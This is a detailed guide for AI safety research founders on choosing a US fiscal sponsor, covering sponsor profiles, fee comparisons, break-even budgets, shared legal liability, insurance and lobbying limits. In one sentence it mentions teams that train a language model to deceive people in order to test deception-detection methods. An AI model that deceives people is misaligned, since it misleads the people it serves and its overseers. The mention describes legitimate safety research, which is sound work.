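A Model A sponsor reports every grant for its projects as its own revenue, so most of the $4.2 million was money for research and training. Much of the $3.4 million was probably project money the teams had not yet spent. Ashgro's fee, which it can spend on its own staff and systems, is a small share of the total. The 2024 return lists a chief executive, Jason Hepburn, who worked 40 hours a week, and two other officers who worked one hour each. None of the three reported any pay from the charity.

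Ashgro's listed projects include AI Safety Info and Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training. AI Safety Camp and Catalyze Impact also receive grants through Ashgro. It also hosts *The Fund For AI Safety*, which appears on the donation website Every.org as a project that would collect gifts and pass them on to others in the field.

### Convergence Analysis

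Convergence Analysis, which hosts a few outside teams alongside its own research, accepts projects on AI safety, AI governance or reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). According to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, a project must spend at least $100,000 a year and start within six months.

According to the same post, Convergence does the usual administration and sends regular reports on the cash balance, while the project does the research, raises the money, and recruits and manages its own people. Convergence does not classify the arrangement under Colvin's models, but it resembles Model A because Convergence holds the money and employs the staff.

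Applicants to Convergence start with one introductory call. Convergence then considers the project's charitable purpose, its source of funding and whether Convergence has capacity, and promises a yes or no within two weeks. Even a quick no helps a team with a grant decision approaching. Convergence says it often refuses projects because it lacks capacity.

Convergence's past and present sponsored projects include Modeling Cooperation, Technologies for Pandemic Defense and a partnership with a research team in Oxford. Impala's *Convergence Analysis* shows how the first two appear in Convergence's tax return for 2023. The return lists Modeling Cooperation as one of Convergence's own programmes, at $113,600, with no indication that an outside team did the work. The entry's summary of the year covers a revised model of competition between AI developers, software for running simulations with it,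 and a draft paper on windfall clauses, under which an AI company would promise to share extreme profits.

Convergence is much smaller than Ashgro. Grantable's *Convergence Analysis* finds eight grants to it, worth $1.1 million in total, in US tax filings between 2020 and 2024. The true total is probably higher, since gifts from individuals and foreign donors do not appear in these filings.

### SparkWell

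Unlike the sponsors above, SparkWell requires its projects to leave. It is a programme of the US charity Anti Entropy, and projects join for 6, 12 or 24 months and aim to become independent by the end. Each project gets a bank account, a company card and a budget, and can hire employees and contractors through Anti Entropy, so the arrangement resembles Model A. According to SparkWell's *Accelerate your nonprofit’s path to impact*, each also has a Project Liaison, who tracks its progress and helps it set up its own legal entity. The project and its liaison meet every month. SparkWell pays the contractor Impact Ops to do the bookkeeping.

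SparkWell accepts projects in any cause but prefers those that could have a large global impact or reduce extreme risks. Only one of its first six projects, AI Safety Brazil, worked on AI safety. It chose the 24-month track and aimed to help the Brazilian government and civil society prepare for AI. The others included a project on fish welfare in Asia, a co-working space in New York and a rehabilitation service for people with lung disease.

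SparkWell checks applicants and their funders before it admits anyone, and it also wants to see confirmed funding, a funding round at an advanced stage or evidence of serious talks with a funder. This can make things difficult for a new project, because some funders want to see a sponsor first. Manifund's *The AI Safety Research Fund* describes one such case. Anti Entropy had accepted the proposed fund on condition that it first raise some money, so the fund's founders asked for donations on Manifund.

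SparkWell will not sponsor a for-profit company, but it may support a charitable part of a venture that also wants investors, after reviewing the details. All 501(c)(3) charities face the same limit. Many AI safety founders now consider both nonprofit and for-profit routes, and they should ask any US sponsor what it can support.

### Players Philanthropy Fund

Players Philanthropy Fund, of Towson, Maryland, came to AI safety from sports and celebrity philanthropy. Its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* gives its mission as providing professional athletes, celebrities and other philanthropists with a simple way to collect and distribute charitable money. The fund became a charity in 2010 and took on its first sponsored project in 2015.

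Players Philanthropy Fund now has about 600 projects, according to its entry in the Fiscal Sponsor Directory. They work in fields including the arts, disaster relief, drug treatment and religion, and the main numerical requirement is a budget of at least $30,000 a year. ProPublica gives the fund's 2024 revenue as $73.2 million, about 17 times Ashgro's, with spending of $63.4 million and assets of $38.6 million. Revenue averaged around $120,000 per project, so the fund normally handles projects the size of a small AI safety team.

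Players Philanthropy Fund offers both Model A and Model C, according to the grants database Kindora, so a team can join with or without its own company. Existing organisations and individuals may apply if they accept the sponsor's terms and follow state registration rules.

The *Founder Toolkit* recommends Players Philanthropy Fund to AI safety founders for its "streamlined onboarding process". The fund has 600 projects, so it needs standard procedures, and a project with ordinary needs may benefit from them. A team that wants its sponsor to run a hiring round or help plan a research retreat should ask whether the standard service includes this.

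### Universities, grantmakers and newcomers

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) mainly helps university research groups. These groups already have a legal home, but university purchasing and hiring can be slow. BERI provides free services to groups that work on existential risk, and it also sponsors some projects. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists BERI's 2023 revenue as $7.3 million, its spending as $7.0 million and its assets as $7.0 million.

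BERI's best-known sponsored project was MATS, which matches new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. BERI's 2023 return lists MATS's two co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, among its own highest-paid staff, and both earned more than BERI's executive director. This is unremarkable under Model A, because a successful project can have more money and more senior employees than the office that administers it.

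BERI sponsored MATS until 2024, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. BERI's finances seem to have weakened that year. Siviq, which compares charities' tax filings, calculates from BERI's 2024 return that its revenue grew faster than at only 13% of similar nonprofits, and its assets faster than at only 2%. The loss of MATS would explain this, although other projects may have ended in the same year.

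The AI Alignment Foundation makes grants, does research and sponsors projects. The software company AE Studio founded it to support approaches to alignment that other funders neglect. According to the *Founder Toolkit*, it funds and sponsors independent researchers, educational programmes and engineers who build interpretability tools. The foundation says it also has its own research portfolio, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, among others.

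Applicants should find out which of these roles the foundation would play. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* offers $12,000 and free computing power for eight weeks of full-time research, but AE Studio's alignment team sets the direction, so fellows work on the foundation's agenda. Anyone who wants a home for an existing project needs a sponsorship agreement instead.

Beacon, which is newer than the others, offers administrative support to researchers who work on catastrophic risks and promises to shield them from bureaucracy. Because its record is short, a founder considering it should ask for the names of current projects and speak to their leaders.

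Manifund is more a funder than a sponsor. Its regranting programme has supported 201 projects, and it sometimes pays a sponsor to host the work. Between 2023 and 2024 its legal entity, Manifold for Charity, made five grants to Ashgro worth $273,837. When Manifund raises money for a named project and passes it on, the payment can look like Model C, but a grantee should not assume that Manifund will employ people or take on a project's liabilities.

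Manifund's staff considered offering those services. In *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship*, one of them writes that a young charity can accept the risk of sometimes falling short on its own paperwork, as start-ups do. The writer thought a fiscal sponsor should meet a higher legal standard, because projects pay it to handle the legal work and accept the liability. That is a sensible test for any sponsor, especially a small or new one.

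### Who was taking new projects in 2026?

Convergence Analysis was inviting applications in August 2026, and Rethink Priorities was accepting expressions of interest in May. The other sponsors in the table were on AISafety.com's list in March. Any of them may have been full by the last months of the year, so a founder should write to several at once and ask when each could start.

| Sponsor | Legal model | Main conditions | Size | Latest sign of intake |
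|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Model A | Fit with its mission; funding in hand or expected | $19.7 million in project costs from launch to the end of 2025 | May 2026 |
| Ashgro | Model A | AI safety; mostly grants and donations | $4.2 million revenue in 2024 | March 2026 |
| Convergence Analysis | Similar to Model A | AI safety, governance or existential risk; at least $100,000 a year | $1.1 million in recorded grants, 2020–2024 | August 2026 |
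| SparkWell | Similar to Model A | Funding secured or close; independence within 24 months | Six projects at launch | March 2026 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | Model A or C | At least $30,000 a year | $73.2 million revenue in 2024 | March 2026 |
| BERI | Similar to Model A in the case of MATS | Existential risk, especially at universities | $7.3 million revenue in 2023 | March 2026 |

A one-year stipend of $40,000 is below Convergence's minimum, but a researcher with that amount could approach Ashgro or Players Philanthropy Fund. A university laboratory that needs an engineer for six months should start with BERI. The team of three with $300,000 meets the financial conditions of every sponsor in the table, so it can choose based on the help it needs and each sponsor's position in the field.

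### A specialist or a generalist?

Of these sponsors, Ashgro is the most clearly specialized in AI safety, and Players Philanthropy Fund is the most clearly generalist. Convergence, BERI and the AI Alignment Foundation are nearly as specialized as Ashgro. Rethink Priorities and SparkWell work across several causes but share many contacts and funders with the AI safety field.

A specialist sponsor already understands AI safety research. The IRS rulings require a sponsor to satisfy itself that a project is charitable, and this research can look odd to an outsider. One team may train a language model to deceive people in order to test methods of detecting deception. Another may spend more on cloud computing than on salaries. Ashgro's staff would recognise both as normal, while a generalist sponsor might need a longer explanation before approving the project or paying the bill.

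A sponsor's knowledge of funders may be even more valuable. Ashgro receives grants for eight entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, so its staff know what that fund's donors ask for and how long the checks take. Rethink Priorities reviews grant applications to the same small group of foundations every year. A project's leaders could learn this themselves, but they would have to do so during their first funding round.

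The same closeness makes a specialist vulnerable. Grantable's *Ashgro Inc* finds $2.9 million in grants to Ashgro from seven funders in tax filings for 2023 and 2024. About 56% came from Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, two large charities that host donor-advised funds, and the filings do not name the donors behind those accounts. Another 28% came from the US charity of Effective Ventures, which has since decided to close. If a few major donors to AI safety stopped giving, Ashgro would lose fee income just as its projects lost their grants.

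Players Philanthropy Fund is much safer in this respect. Grantable's *Players Philanthropy Fund Inc* lists 145 funders, including the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the National Football League's charitable foundation. It also lists three grants from Effective Ventures totalling $381,200, about 0.5% of the sponsor's revenue for 2024 alone. A collapse in AI safety funding would hurt the AI safety teams at Players Philanthropy Fund, but the sponsor would still be there to run their payroll.

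A sponsor's distance from the field also affects a project's legal risks. *EA orgs’ legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing* points out that many effective altruism groups that look separate are legally one entity because they share a sponsor, and argues that this makes them more cautious and less open. A project at a generalist sponsor also shares a legal entity with other projects, but few of them will have the same donors, critics or controversies. In exchange, it takes on unrelated risks, such as a child being injured at another project's sports camp.

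Some specialist sponsors, including Rethink Priorities, Convergence and the AI Alignment Foundation, also raise money for their own research. Rethink Priorities sought up to $525,000 for its new AI Strategy team in 2026. These sponsors may therefore approach the same foundations as the projects they sponsor. This isn't necessarily harmful, and a sponsor that does research may give better advice. But a founder should ask how the sponsor handles the overlap and whether its researchers can see the project's unpublished plans. These questions matter less with Ashgro and Players Philanthropy Fund, which exist mainly to run other people's projects.

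Founders of similar projects have chosen sponsors both inside and outside the AI safety field. The Fund For AI Safety chose Ashgro, while Align AI Charitable Foundation, which also raises money for safety research, is sponsored by the Edward Charles Foundation, which is outside the field. Such a fund needs little specialist help because it has few employees and no computing bills, and it may benefit from a sponsor recognized by donors who have never heard of the usual AI safety institutions.

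A project can also buy the specialist help separately. It might use Players Philanthropy Fund as its fiscal sponsor and pay an operations contractor that knows AI safety to recruit its staff, much as SparkWell pays Impact Ops for bookkeeping. The sponsor would have to approve the contract, and the project would pay two providers. For the team in California, London and Prague, this makes sense only if they can already manage most of their own operations. If they need a visa or a first hire within months, Rethink Priorities is more practical, provided it has room for them.

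## What does sponsorship cost, and what does it save?

Rethink Priorities offers the widest range of services, and its fees for new projects typically start at 14%, about twice what some other sponsors of AI safety projects charge. Ashgro typically charges 5% to 10%, with a higher rate for projects that are harder to run. Convergence Analysis charges about 7%, and so does SparkWell, according to *Announcing SparkWell*.

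The table also includes two sponsors from outside AI safety. Social Good Fund publishes an unusually detailed price list, and Educopia has set new rates for projects that join after June 2026.

| Sponsor | Published fee | Charged on | Approximate fee on a $300,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | Not stated | $42,000 |
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% | Income | $15,000–$30,000 |
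| Convergence Analysis | About 7% | Spending | $20,000 |
| SparkWell | 7% | Income | $21,000 |
| Social Good Fund (Model A) | 8%, falling in steps to 3%, plus $29 a month | Income | $24,300 |
| Educopia (Model A) | 15% | Income | $45,000 |

A fee of 14% is ordinary for Model A. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) puts the usual fee at 10% to 15% for Model A and 4% to 9% for Model C. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts*, which covers 376 sponsors, gives 5% to 10% as the most common fee. But 237 of those sponsors offer Model C and only 174 offer Model A, which probably pulls the figure down. By these standards, Ashgro, Convergence and SparkWell charge low fees for sponsors that employ a project's staff.

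### Can a sponsor manage on 7%?

A low fee is a good deal only if it lets the sponsor pay its own staff. Kelly and Joy (2025) interviewed people from nine sponsors for *Maine Fiscal Sponsorship Landscape Analysis*. These sponsors thought a fee of 5% to 10% of a project's budget could cover only minimal services to a mature organisation. They considered 10% to 15% often sustainable, and 15% to 18% enough for a moderate range of services to a young organisation.

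Sponsors have an interest in saying that fees should be higher, but a national survey supports the claim. Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire (2023), in *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023*, collected data from 100 US sponsors, 39 of which gave enough detail to compare their costs with their fees. Most of the sponsors that recovered most of their costs but still needed some subsidy spent an amount equal to 10% to 20% of their projects' expenses on providing the service. Most of those that had a surplus after covering all their costs spent less than 10%. About half of all sponsors with annual expenses under $10 million were not recovering their full costs.

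A sponsor can cover its costs with a 7% fee if it keeps overhead low, but many small sponsors rely on other income. SparkWell, for example, started with a grant from EA Funds as well as its fees. A founder should ask a sponsor with a low fee how it pays its staff, and what would happen to the fee if a subsidy ended.

### Income or spending?

A project that spends its whole grant pays about the same whether its sponsor charges on income or on spending. If the three researchers in California, London and Prague bring their $300,000 to SparkWell, SparkWell keeps $21,000 and they have $279,000 to spend. Convergence would charge 7% of their spending, or about $19,600, leaving them about $280,400.

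The difference grows if the project stops early. For example, if the team closes after six months with half its money unspent, a sponsor that charges on spending has earned about $9,800, while one that charges on income has earned its full $21,000, unless the agreement provides for a refund.

The base for the fee also affects how much to ask a funder for. If the researchers need $300,000 for the work itself and their sponsor keeps 14% of all income, they need to ask for about $349,000, which is $300,000 divided by 0.86. If they just added 14% and asked for $342,000, they would be left with $294,120. Some of the projects that Kelly and Joy interviewed resented fees that reduced their programme money, and wanted funders to pay the fee as a separate budget item.

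Lost interest is a less visible cost. Petkeviciute and colleagues found that 68% of the sponsors that answered the question put interest on project funds into their own general budget. If the $300,000 arrives on the first day and the team spends it evenly over a year, the average balance is about $150,000. At 4% interest, the sponsor would earn $6,000, or another 2% of the grant. A project with several years' money in the bank has good reason to ask who keeps the interest.

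Sponsors also differ in what they bill separately. Social Good Fund charges extra for special insurance, project-specific legal advice and correcting payroll mistakes the project caused. Superbloom (2026), which sponsors projects under Model A, bills them directly for needs beyond its standard services. Northeastern University School of Law warns of set-up fees and card-processing charges. By contrast, Code for Society's basic price includes monthly financial reports and an annual audit by an independent accountant, according to its *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees*. Projects with staff abroad should ask whether the fee covers the employer of record.

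### What independence costs

Applying for tax exemption is one of the cheapest parts of running a charity. The founder of High Impact Alliance reports in *My experience starting a 501c3* that filing the long IRS form cost $605, with $600 going to the application fee and $5 to a trial of a legal website. The work took about 10 hours, including writing the bylaws and a conflict-of-interest policy. A group that hires a lawyer will pay much more, but this is a one-time expense.

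The larger costs, such as bookkeeping, payroll and insurance, recur every year. Using a law firm to register for fundraising nationwide can cost around $10,000 a year, though a research group with a few institutional funders may need only one or two registrations. Many small charities don't need an audit until their revenue passes a state's threshold or a funder asks for one. The biggest cost is usually the salary of the person who does or supervises all this work.

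The budget below is an illustration for a small research charity. The amounts are assumptions, and a founder should replace them with local quotations.

| Item | Assumed cost per year |
|---|---|
| Half of an operations manager's pay and benefits | $50,000 |
| Bookkeeping and tax return | $14,000 |
| Audit | $12,000 |
| Insurance | $6,000 |
| State registration and legal advice | $5,000 |
| Payroll service | $3,000 |
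| Total | $90,000 |

Trust for Conservation Innovation, the sponsor that published a white paper in 2014, gave much higher figures. It estimated that a new charity with $1 million in revenue would spend $340,000 on incorporation and administration, while a sponsor would charge $90,000. At $5 million in revenue, the charity would spend $360,000 and the sponsor would charge $325,000.

These totals include the one-off costs of incorporating, so later years would cost less. They also include fundraising support, grant administration and advice on growth, which a small research group might do without. The Trust sold sponsorship, so it had a reason to make independence look expensive. A charity that spent a third of its income on administration would have trouble justifying that to its donors. Still, the estimate shows how much the cost of independence depends on the standard of administration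 a project wants.

### The break-even budget

Most of an independent charity's administrative costs are fixed, while a sponsor's fee rises with the project's budget. Sponsorship is therefore cheaper for small projects and independence is cheaper for large ones. The budget at which the two cost the same depends on four quantities:

- B is the project's annual budget.
- f is the sponsor fee, as a share of that budget.
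- F is the fixed yearly cost of independence.
- v is the variable cost of independence, meaning the extra administration needed for each additional dollar of budget.

Sponsorship costs fB a year and independence costs F + vB. Setting the two equal and solving for B gives the break-even budget:

B* = F / (f − v)

If independence has a fixed cost (F) of $90,000 and a variable cost (v) of 2% of the budget, a project that pays a 14% sponsorship fee breaks even at a budget of $90,000 / 0.12, or $750,000. At that budget, sponsorship and independence would each cost $105,000. With an 8% fee, the project breaks even at $1.5 million.

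The result is sensitive to the fixed cost, as the next table shows. A charity's fixed cost might be $30,000 if its founder does the administration without extra pay and it pays only for bookkeeping and insurance. It might be $60,000 if the charity hires contractors for a few hours a week instead of a half-time manager.

| Sponsor fee | Break-even if F = $30,000 | If F = $60,000 | If F = $90,000 |
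|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $600,000 | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| 8% | $500,000 | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| 10% | $375,000 | $750,000 | $1.1 million |
| 14% | $250,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |

For the team with $300,000, independence would cost $96,000 a year with the fuller administration, far more than any fee in the earlier table. With the leanest administration it would cost $36,000, which is $6,000 less than a 14% fee but $15,000 more than a 7% fee. The team would also need a founder willing to do the books.

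Contractors make the middle column a realistic choice. Impact Ops, SparkWell's bookkeeping contractor, grew from three co-founders to 11 specialists in two years and supported more than 50 organisations, according to its *Lessons learned from two years supporting high impact*. A charity that buys 10 hours of specialist time a week does not have to find one person who is good at accounts, employment law and recruitment.

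The Trust for Conservation Innovation's figures give a very different break-even point. In its example, the cost of independence rises by only $20,000 when revenue grows by $4 million, which implies a variable cost of 0.5% of revenue and a fixed cost of about $335,000. A project paying a 14% fee would then break even at about $2.5 million in revenue, and one paying 6.5% at about $5.6 million. The Trust thought the true break-even point was higher still, because its comparison left out IRS delays, the demands on leaders' attention and the legal risk of running a charity.

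Some real projects stay with expensive sponsors even when their budgets exceed the illustrative $750,000. Rethink Priorities' seven projects in 2024 had an average forecast budget of about $920,000. One or two very large projects may have raised that average, and some projects may have negotiated a lower rate. But Rethink Priorities also recruits staff and arranges visas, which the $90,000 budget does not cover, so some of these projects may have got a better service than they could have built for the same money.

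### Paying a fee on computing power

A large computing bill can make a percentage fee very poor value. Suppose a team spends $500,000 a year on salaries and ordinary expenses. A sponsor that charges 14% costs it $70,000, while independence with the fuller administration would cost $100,000. Then a foundation gives the team another $500,000 to rent processors for one large experiment.

If the sponsor charges its full rate on the new money, its fee doubles to $140,000. An independent charity's costs would hardly change, because the purchase would add only one contract and a few invoices. Sponsorship, which was $30,000 cheaper than independence before the purchase, would then be $40,000 more expensive.

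A small change to the formula allows for such purchases. Let C be the computing bill and g the fee that the sponsor charges on it, and assume that the bill adds nothing to the cost of independence. The break-even budget for everything except computing is then:

B* = (F − gC) / (f − v)

With a 14% fee on everything, a $500,000 computing bill lowers the break-even from $750,000 to about $167,000. With an 8% fee on everything, it falls from $1.5 million to about $833,000. If a sponsor that normally charges 14% agrees to charge 3% on computing, the break-even falls only to $625,000.

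None of the four AI safety sponsors in the fee table publishes a discount for spending on computing. Rethink Priorities and Ashgro adjust their rates to a project's size and complexity, so a team can negotiate. The team can reasonably point out that paying $500,000 to one cloud provider takes far less work to administer than paying $500,000 in salaries.

Some sponsors charge lower rates on any large sum. Social Good Fund charges a Model A project 8% on the first $500,000 it receives in a calendar year, 7% on the next $500,000 and 6% on the $500,000 after that. The team would pay $40,000 on its ordinary budget and $35,000 on the computing grant. Because the tiers start again each January, it would pay $5,000 more if the two grants arrived in different years. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rethink Charity* is an older entry for a charity separate from Rethink Priorities. It lists rates that fall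 faster: 7% on the first $200,000, 3.5% on the next $800,000 and 2% above $1 million. At those rates, the fee on the computing grant would be $17,500.

A team can also ask a cloud company to donate computing credits, so that no cash passes through the sponsor. The team should first check whether the sponsor counts donated credits as income.

### Founders' time and an earlier start

The break-even calculation so far leaves out the founders' time. An operations manager can do the payroll, but the founders of an independent charity still have to recruit the manager, find board members, prepare for board meetings and read the accounts. If this takes 150 hours a year and an hour of their time is worth $80, it adds $12,000 to the annual fixed cost of independence. The break-even rises from $750,000 to $850,000 at a 14% fee, and from $1.5 million to $1.7 million at 8%.

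The $90,000 budget already pays for half an operations manager, so the extra $12,000 should include only the work that would remain with the founders. Otherwise, the estimate would count the same hours twice. Sponsorship also takes time, which founders should subtract from the saving. A project's leaders have to document expenses in the sponsor's format, use its software and wait for it to approve contracts.

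Starting earlier can be worth more than the time saved. A sponsored team can begin work when its grant arrives, whereas a new charity may wait about six months for IRS approval. The grant money is still there after the wait, but the results come later, and tests of one generation of AI models may be less useful once developers have released the next. The researchers may also take other jobs in the meantime.

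Suppose the foundation would value the three researchers' results 10% less if they came six months late. On a $300,000 grant, the delay would cost $30,000, which is more than a year's fee at 7% and most of a year's fee at 14%. But the team gains this only once and pays the fee every year. Spread over three years, the earlier start is worth $10,000 a year, and after that it should not influence whether the project stays with its sponsor.

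### How good is the evidence for savings?

The evidence that sponsorship saves AI safety projects time comes mainly from the projects' own leaders. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch, credits Rethink Priorities with freeing "hundreds of hours" that Epoch would have spent on operations, and writes that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring rounds without the help. Chris Akin, the chief operating officer of Apollo Research, writes that sponsorship let Apollo launch far more quickly. Wrena Sproat, who directs the Global Challenges Project, says that the sponsor's team took work off the project's leaders and made its processes more systematic. One of Rethink Priorities' leaders has estimated that it saved Epoch at least a year, counting the time needed to file paperwork and hire a chief operating officer.

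These accounts are plausible, and the first three come from people who knew what the work involved. But Rethink Priorities published them on the page where it advertises the service, and the praise for Ashgro from AI Safety Info's coordinator appears on Ashgro's home page. Sponsors have no reason to advertise the views of disappointed clients, and there may be nobody left to ask about projects that closed early.

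The testimonials also lack a comparison with being independent. An independent Epoch would probably have hired somebody to handle operations, so the saving is the difference between that person's cost and the sponsor's fee. Sevilla also does not say how many hours Epoch spent dealing with its sponsor. Because he specifically mentions hiring rounds, his experience is better evidence for a sponsor that recruits staff than for a cheaper one that only handles money and payroll.

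The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute is a more informative case because it had already done the paperwork to become independent before it joined Rethink Priorities, so sponsorship could not save it the cost of setting up. Its director did not want to hire anyone for operations, even part-time. Rethink Priorities had a team that already knew the work, and it would have to find a replacement if the institute's contact there left. The director also expected Rethink Priorities to object to careless financial practices, though not to help much with strategy.

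The institute's choice suggests that ongoing administration was a bigger burden than founding the charity, which is consistent with the 10 hours that High Impact Alliance's founder spent on the IRS form. But this is one small organisation's decision, and a group that already has a good operations manager might choose differently.

No sector survey among these sources measures how much projects save. Petkeviciute and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 696 organisations they believed were sponsors, and 100 took part. They asked about the sponsors' finances, staff and practices, but did not compare sponsored projects with similar independent charities. They describe earlier research as largely qualitative and anecdotal.

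Kelly and Joy also asked organisations in Maine what they would need from a sponsor. Of 263 survey respondents, 109 answered this question. About 47% chose donated staff support and the same share chose help with writing grant applications, while only 29% chose use of the sponsor's charitable status. Yet potential sponsors were most likely to offer charitable status (83%). Most of the organisations surveyed were already nonprofits, so they needed a sponsor's status less than a new research team would. Still, the answers suggest that a basic service may leave a project with much of the work it hoped to hand over.

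The best indirect evidence for savings comes from staffing. Petkeviciute and colleagues found that sponsors with small portfolios had substantially more staff per project than sponsors with large ones, which they interpret as an economy of scale. The difference could also arise because large sponsors have simpler projects or give each one less attention. Even if large sponsors do save money, the survey does not show how much of the savings they pass on to projects through lower fees.

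## What risks and restrictions do projects with the same sponsor share?

Under Model A, a sponsor's projects are all parts of one legal entity. If one project harms someone, lobbies too much or alarms a large donor, the others can lose money or services.

### How a claim against one project reaches the others

A Model A project is not a legal entity, so an injured person sues the sponsor instead. According to Nonprofit Law Blog, the sponsor is generally responsible for a project's liabilities even if it did not know about them. The effect on other projects depends on which money can be used to pay the claim.

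A sponsor might hold $5 million, of which $4.6 million is restricted to 20 projects and $400,000 is its own unrestricted reserve. If a former employee of one project wins $700,000 for wrongful dismissal and the insurer pays the policy maximum of $500,000, the sponsor must pay the other $200,000. Chiodini and Colvin write that a claimant generally cannot take restricted money held for one project to settle a debt that arose from another. The sponsor would therefore pay from its reserve, and perhaps from the fund of the project that employed the claimant. The other 19 projects would keep their grants, but the sponsor might lose half the reserve it needs to maintain payroll and accounting services in a bad year.

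If the award were $1.5 million, the shortfall would be $1 million, which is more than the reserve. The claimant's lawyers would then look closely at the restricted funds. Chiodini and Colvin think these funds are hard for a claimant to reach, but the protection depends largely on the wording that created the restriction. If donors did not restrict their gifts in writing, the sponsor should send them an acknowledgement saying it will use the money only for the project. A claim this large could also make the sponsor insolvent, which would disrupt even projects whose money is safe.

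Research projects spend much of their money on salaries, so employment disputes are a risk. A project director may be managing people for the first time, but the sponsor is responsible for any discrimination, harassment or unpaid overtime. Sponsors therefore often require projects to follow the sponsor's procedures for hiring and dismissal.

A project director can cause trouble for the sponsor by signing a contract without asking it first. *Navigating Fiscal Sponsorship*, a compliance guide, describes sponsors that learned of a project's contract only after something had gone wrong. For example, an AI safety team with a one-year grant might sign a two-year contract for cloud computing. If the director appeared to have authority to sign, the provider could probably make the sponsor pay for the second year.

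If a training programme leaks applicants' CVs, references or visa documents, the sponsor has to notify the applicants and deal with regulators. A data breach can also affect other projects directly if they share the sponsor's systems. For example, a leak from the sponsor's payroll system exposes the data of every project's staff.

The risk of a defamation claim is greatest for projects that criticise AI companies. If a report makes a false and damaging claim about a company, the company can sue the sponsor as the publisher, and even a successful defence can be expensive. Copyright poses a similar risk for teams that build datasets. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsor Due Diligence* warns that a sponsor may be responsible for a project's infringement.

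An established group that joins a sponsor may also bring old liabilities with it. In Adler & Colvin's *Successor Liability in a Model A Fiscal Sponsorship*, Steven Chiodini explains that courts sometimes hold the buyer of a business liable for what the business did before the sale, especially if the same staff carry on the same work. He knew of no case in which a court had applied this to a fiscal sponsor, but a court could, because most established groups keep their staff and their work when they join one.

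### What insurance and indemnities cover

A Model A sponsor normally buys insurance for all its projects together. Policies usually limit what the insurer will pay in a year, so one large claim can use up the other projects' cover. Colleen Lazanich, who runs an insurance brokerage for nonprofits, says in *Fiscal Sponsorships: Managing Risk and Reward* that some insurers exclude projects the sponsor did not disclose. She recommends disclosing all projects again at every renewal. A basic liability policy may not cover publications or personal data, so a project should check with its sponsor that the policy covers its actual work.

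Contentious work can make insurance hard to buy. In 2025, as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee and congressional office the group had spoken to, according to Futurism. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that received such demands. When Johnston then tried to buy insurance, every insurer he approached refused, and at least one cited the dispute, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025). If a Model A project received a similar subpoena, its sponsor would have to respond and might have trouble renewing the policy that covers its other projects.

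Sponsors also use indemnities, which are promises by one party to cover another's losses. An indemnity protects the sponsor only to the extent that the party who gave it can pay. A Model A project has no money of its own, and a charity that transfers its work to a sponsor often closes afterwards. Adler & Colvin suggest that a sponsor can ask the project's leaders for a personal indemnity, but a researcher on a $60,000 salary should be very reluctant to sign one and could not pay a large claim.

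### What Model C and Model L change

Under Model C, the project bears most of the legal risk. The sponsor is liable only as an ordinary grantmaker would be, so a lawsuit against one grantee should not affect the others. But the project has to buy nearly all the insurance that a Model A sponsor would have provided. Lazanich also advises sponsors to obtain an indemnity from the project and to be named on its liability policy. Arranging all this is a lot of work for a small project, such as three researchers with a one-year grant.

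Under Model L, the project's debts belong to a limited liability company that the sponsor owns. A court can still "pierce the veil" and make the sponsor pay. Chiodini and Colvin explain that courts consider whether the company kept proper records and kept its money separate from its owner's, whether the owner ran it day to day, and whether it had enough capital. A project with little more than next month's payroll in its account is weak on capital. Forming the company in Delaware or Nevada helps, because courts there are reluctant to pierce the veil.

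Chiodini and Colvin thought Model L might be worth the added work and expense only for sponsors that had large unrestricted assets or wanted extra security, because restricted funds already have some protection. The company's managers must hold regular meetings and keep minutes, and some states charge it taxes and fees. The company is also not separate from its sponsor for federal income tax, so if it lobbies, overpays an insider or supports a candidate, the tax authorities treat the sponsor as having done so.

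### One lobbying limit for every project

A 501(c)(3) charity can lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its activities. Since "substantial" is vague, most public charities can choose a numerical limit instead, called the 501(h) expenditure test. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the limit is 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity reaches that maximum when it spends $17 million on its exempt purposes in a year.

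Because the percentage of spending allowed for lobbying falls as total spending grows, projects that share a sponsor can have a lower combined lobbying limit than they would as separate organizations. For example, suppose a sponsor spends $4 million a year, with $1.5 million going to each of two AI policy teams and $1 million to research projects that do no lobbying. One team plans to spend $200,000 lobbying for a state bill on model audits, and the other $190,000 lobbying Congress.

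| | Annual spending | Lobbying limit | Planned lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit team, if independent | $1.5 million | $225,000 | $200,000 |
| Congress team, if independent | $1.5 million | $225,000 | $190,000 |
| Sponsor with both teams | $4 million | $350,000 | $390,000 |

Both teams would be within their lobbying limits if they were independent charities. Under the sponsor, they together exceed its limit by $40,000, and the sponsor owes a 25% tax on the excess ($10,000). If the sponsor lobbies excessively over a four-year period, it may lose its tax exemption, and the research projects would lose theirs too.

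Spending on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators, may not exceed a quarter of the total lobbying limit (Political Law Briefing, 2026), so the two teams would share at most $87,500 for it.

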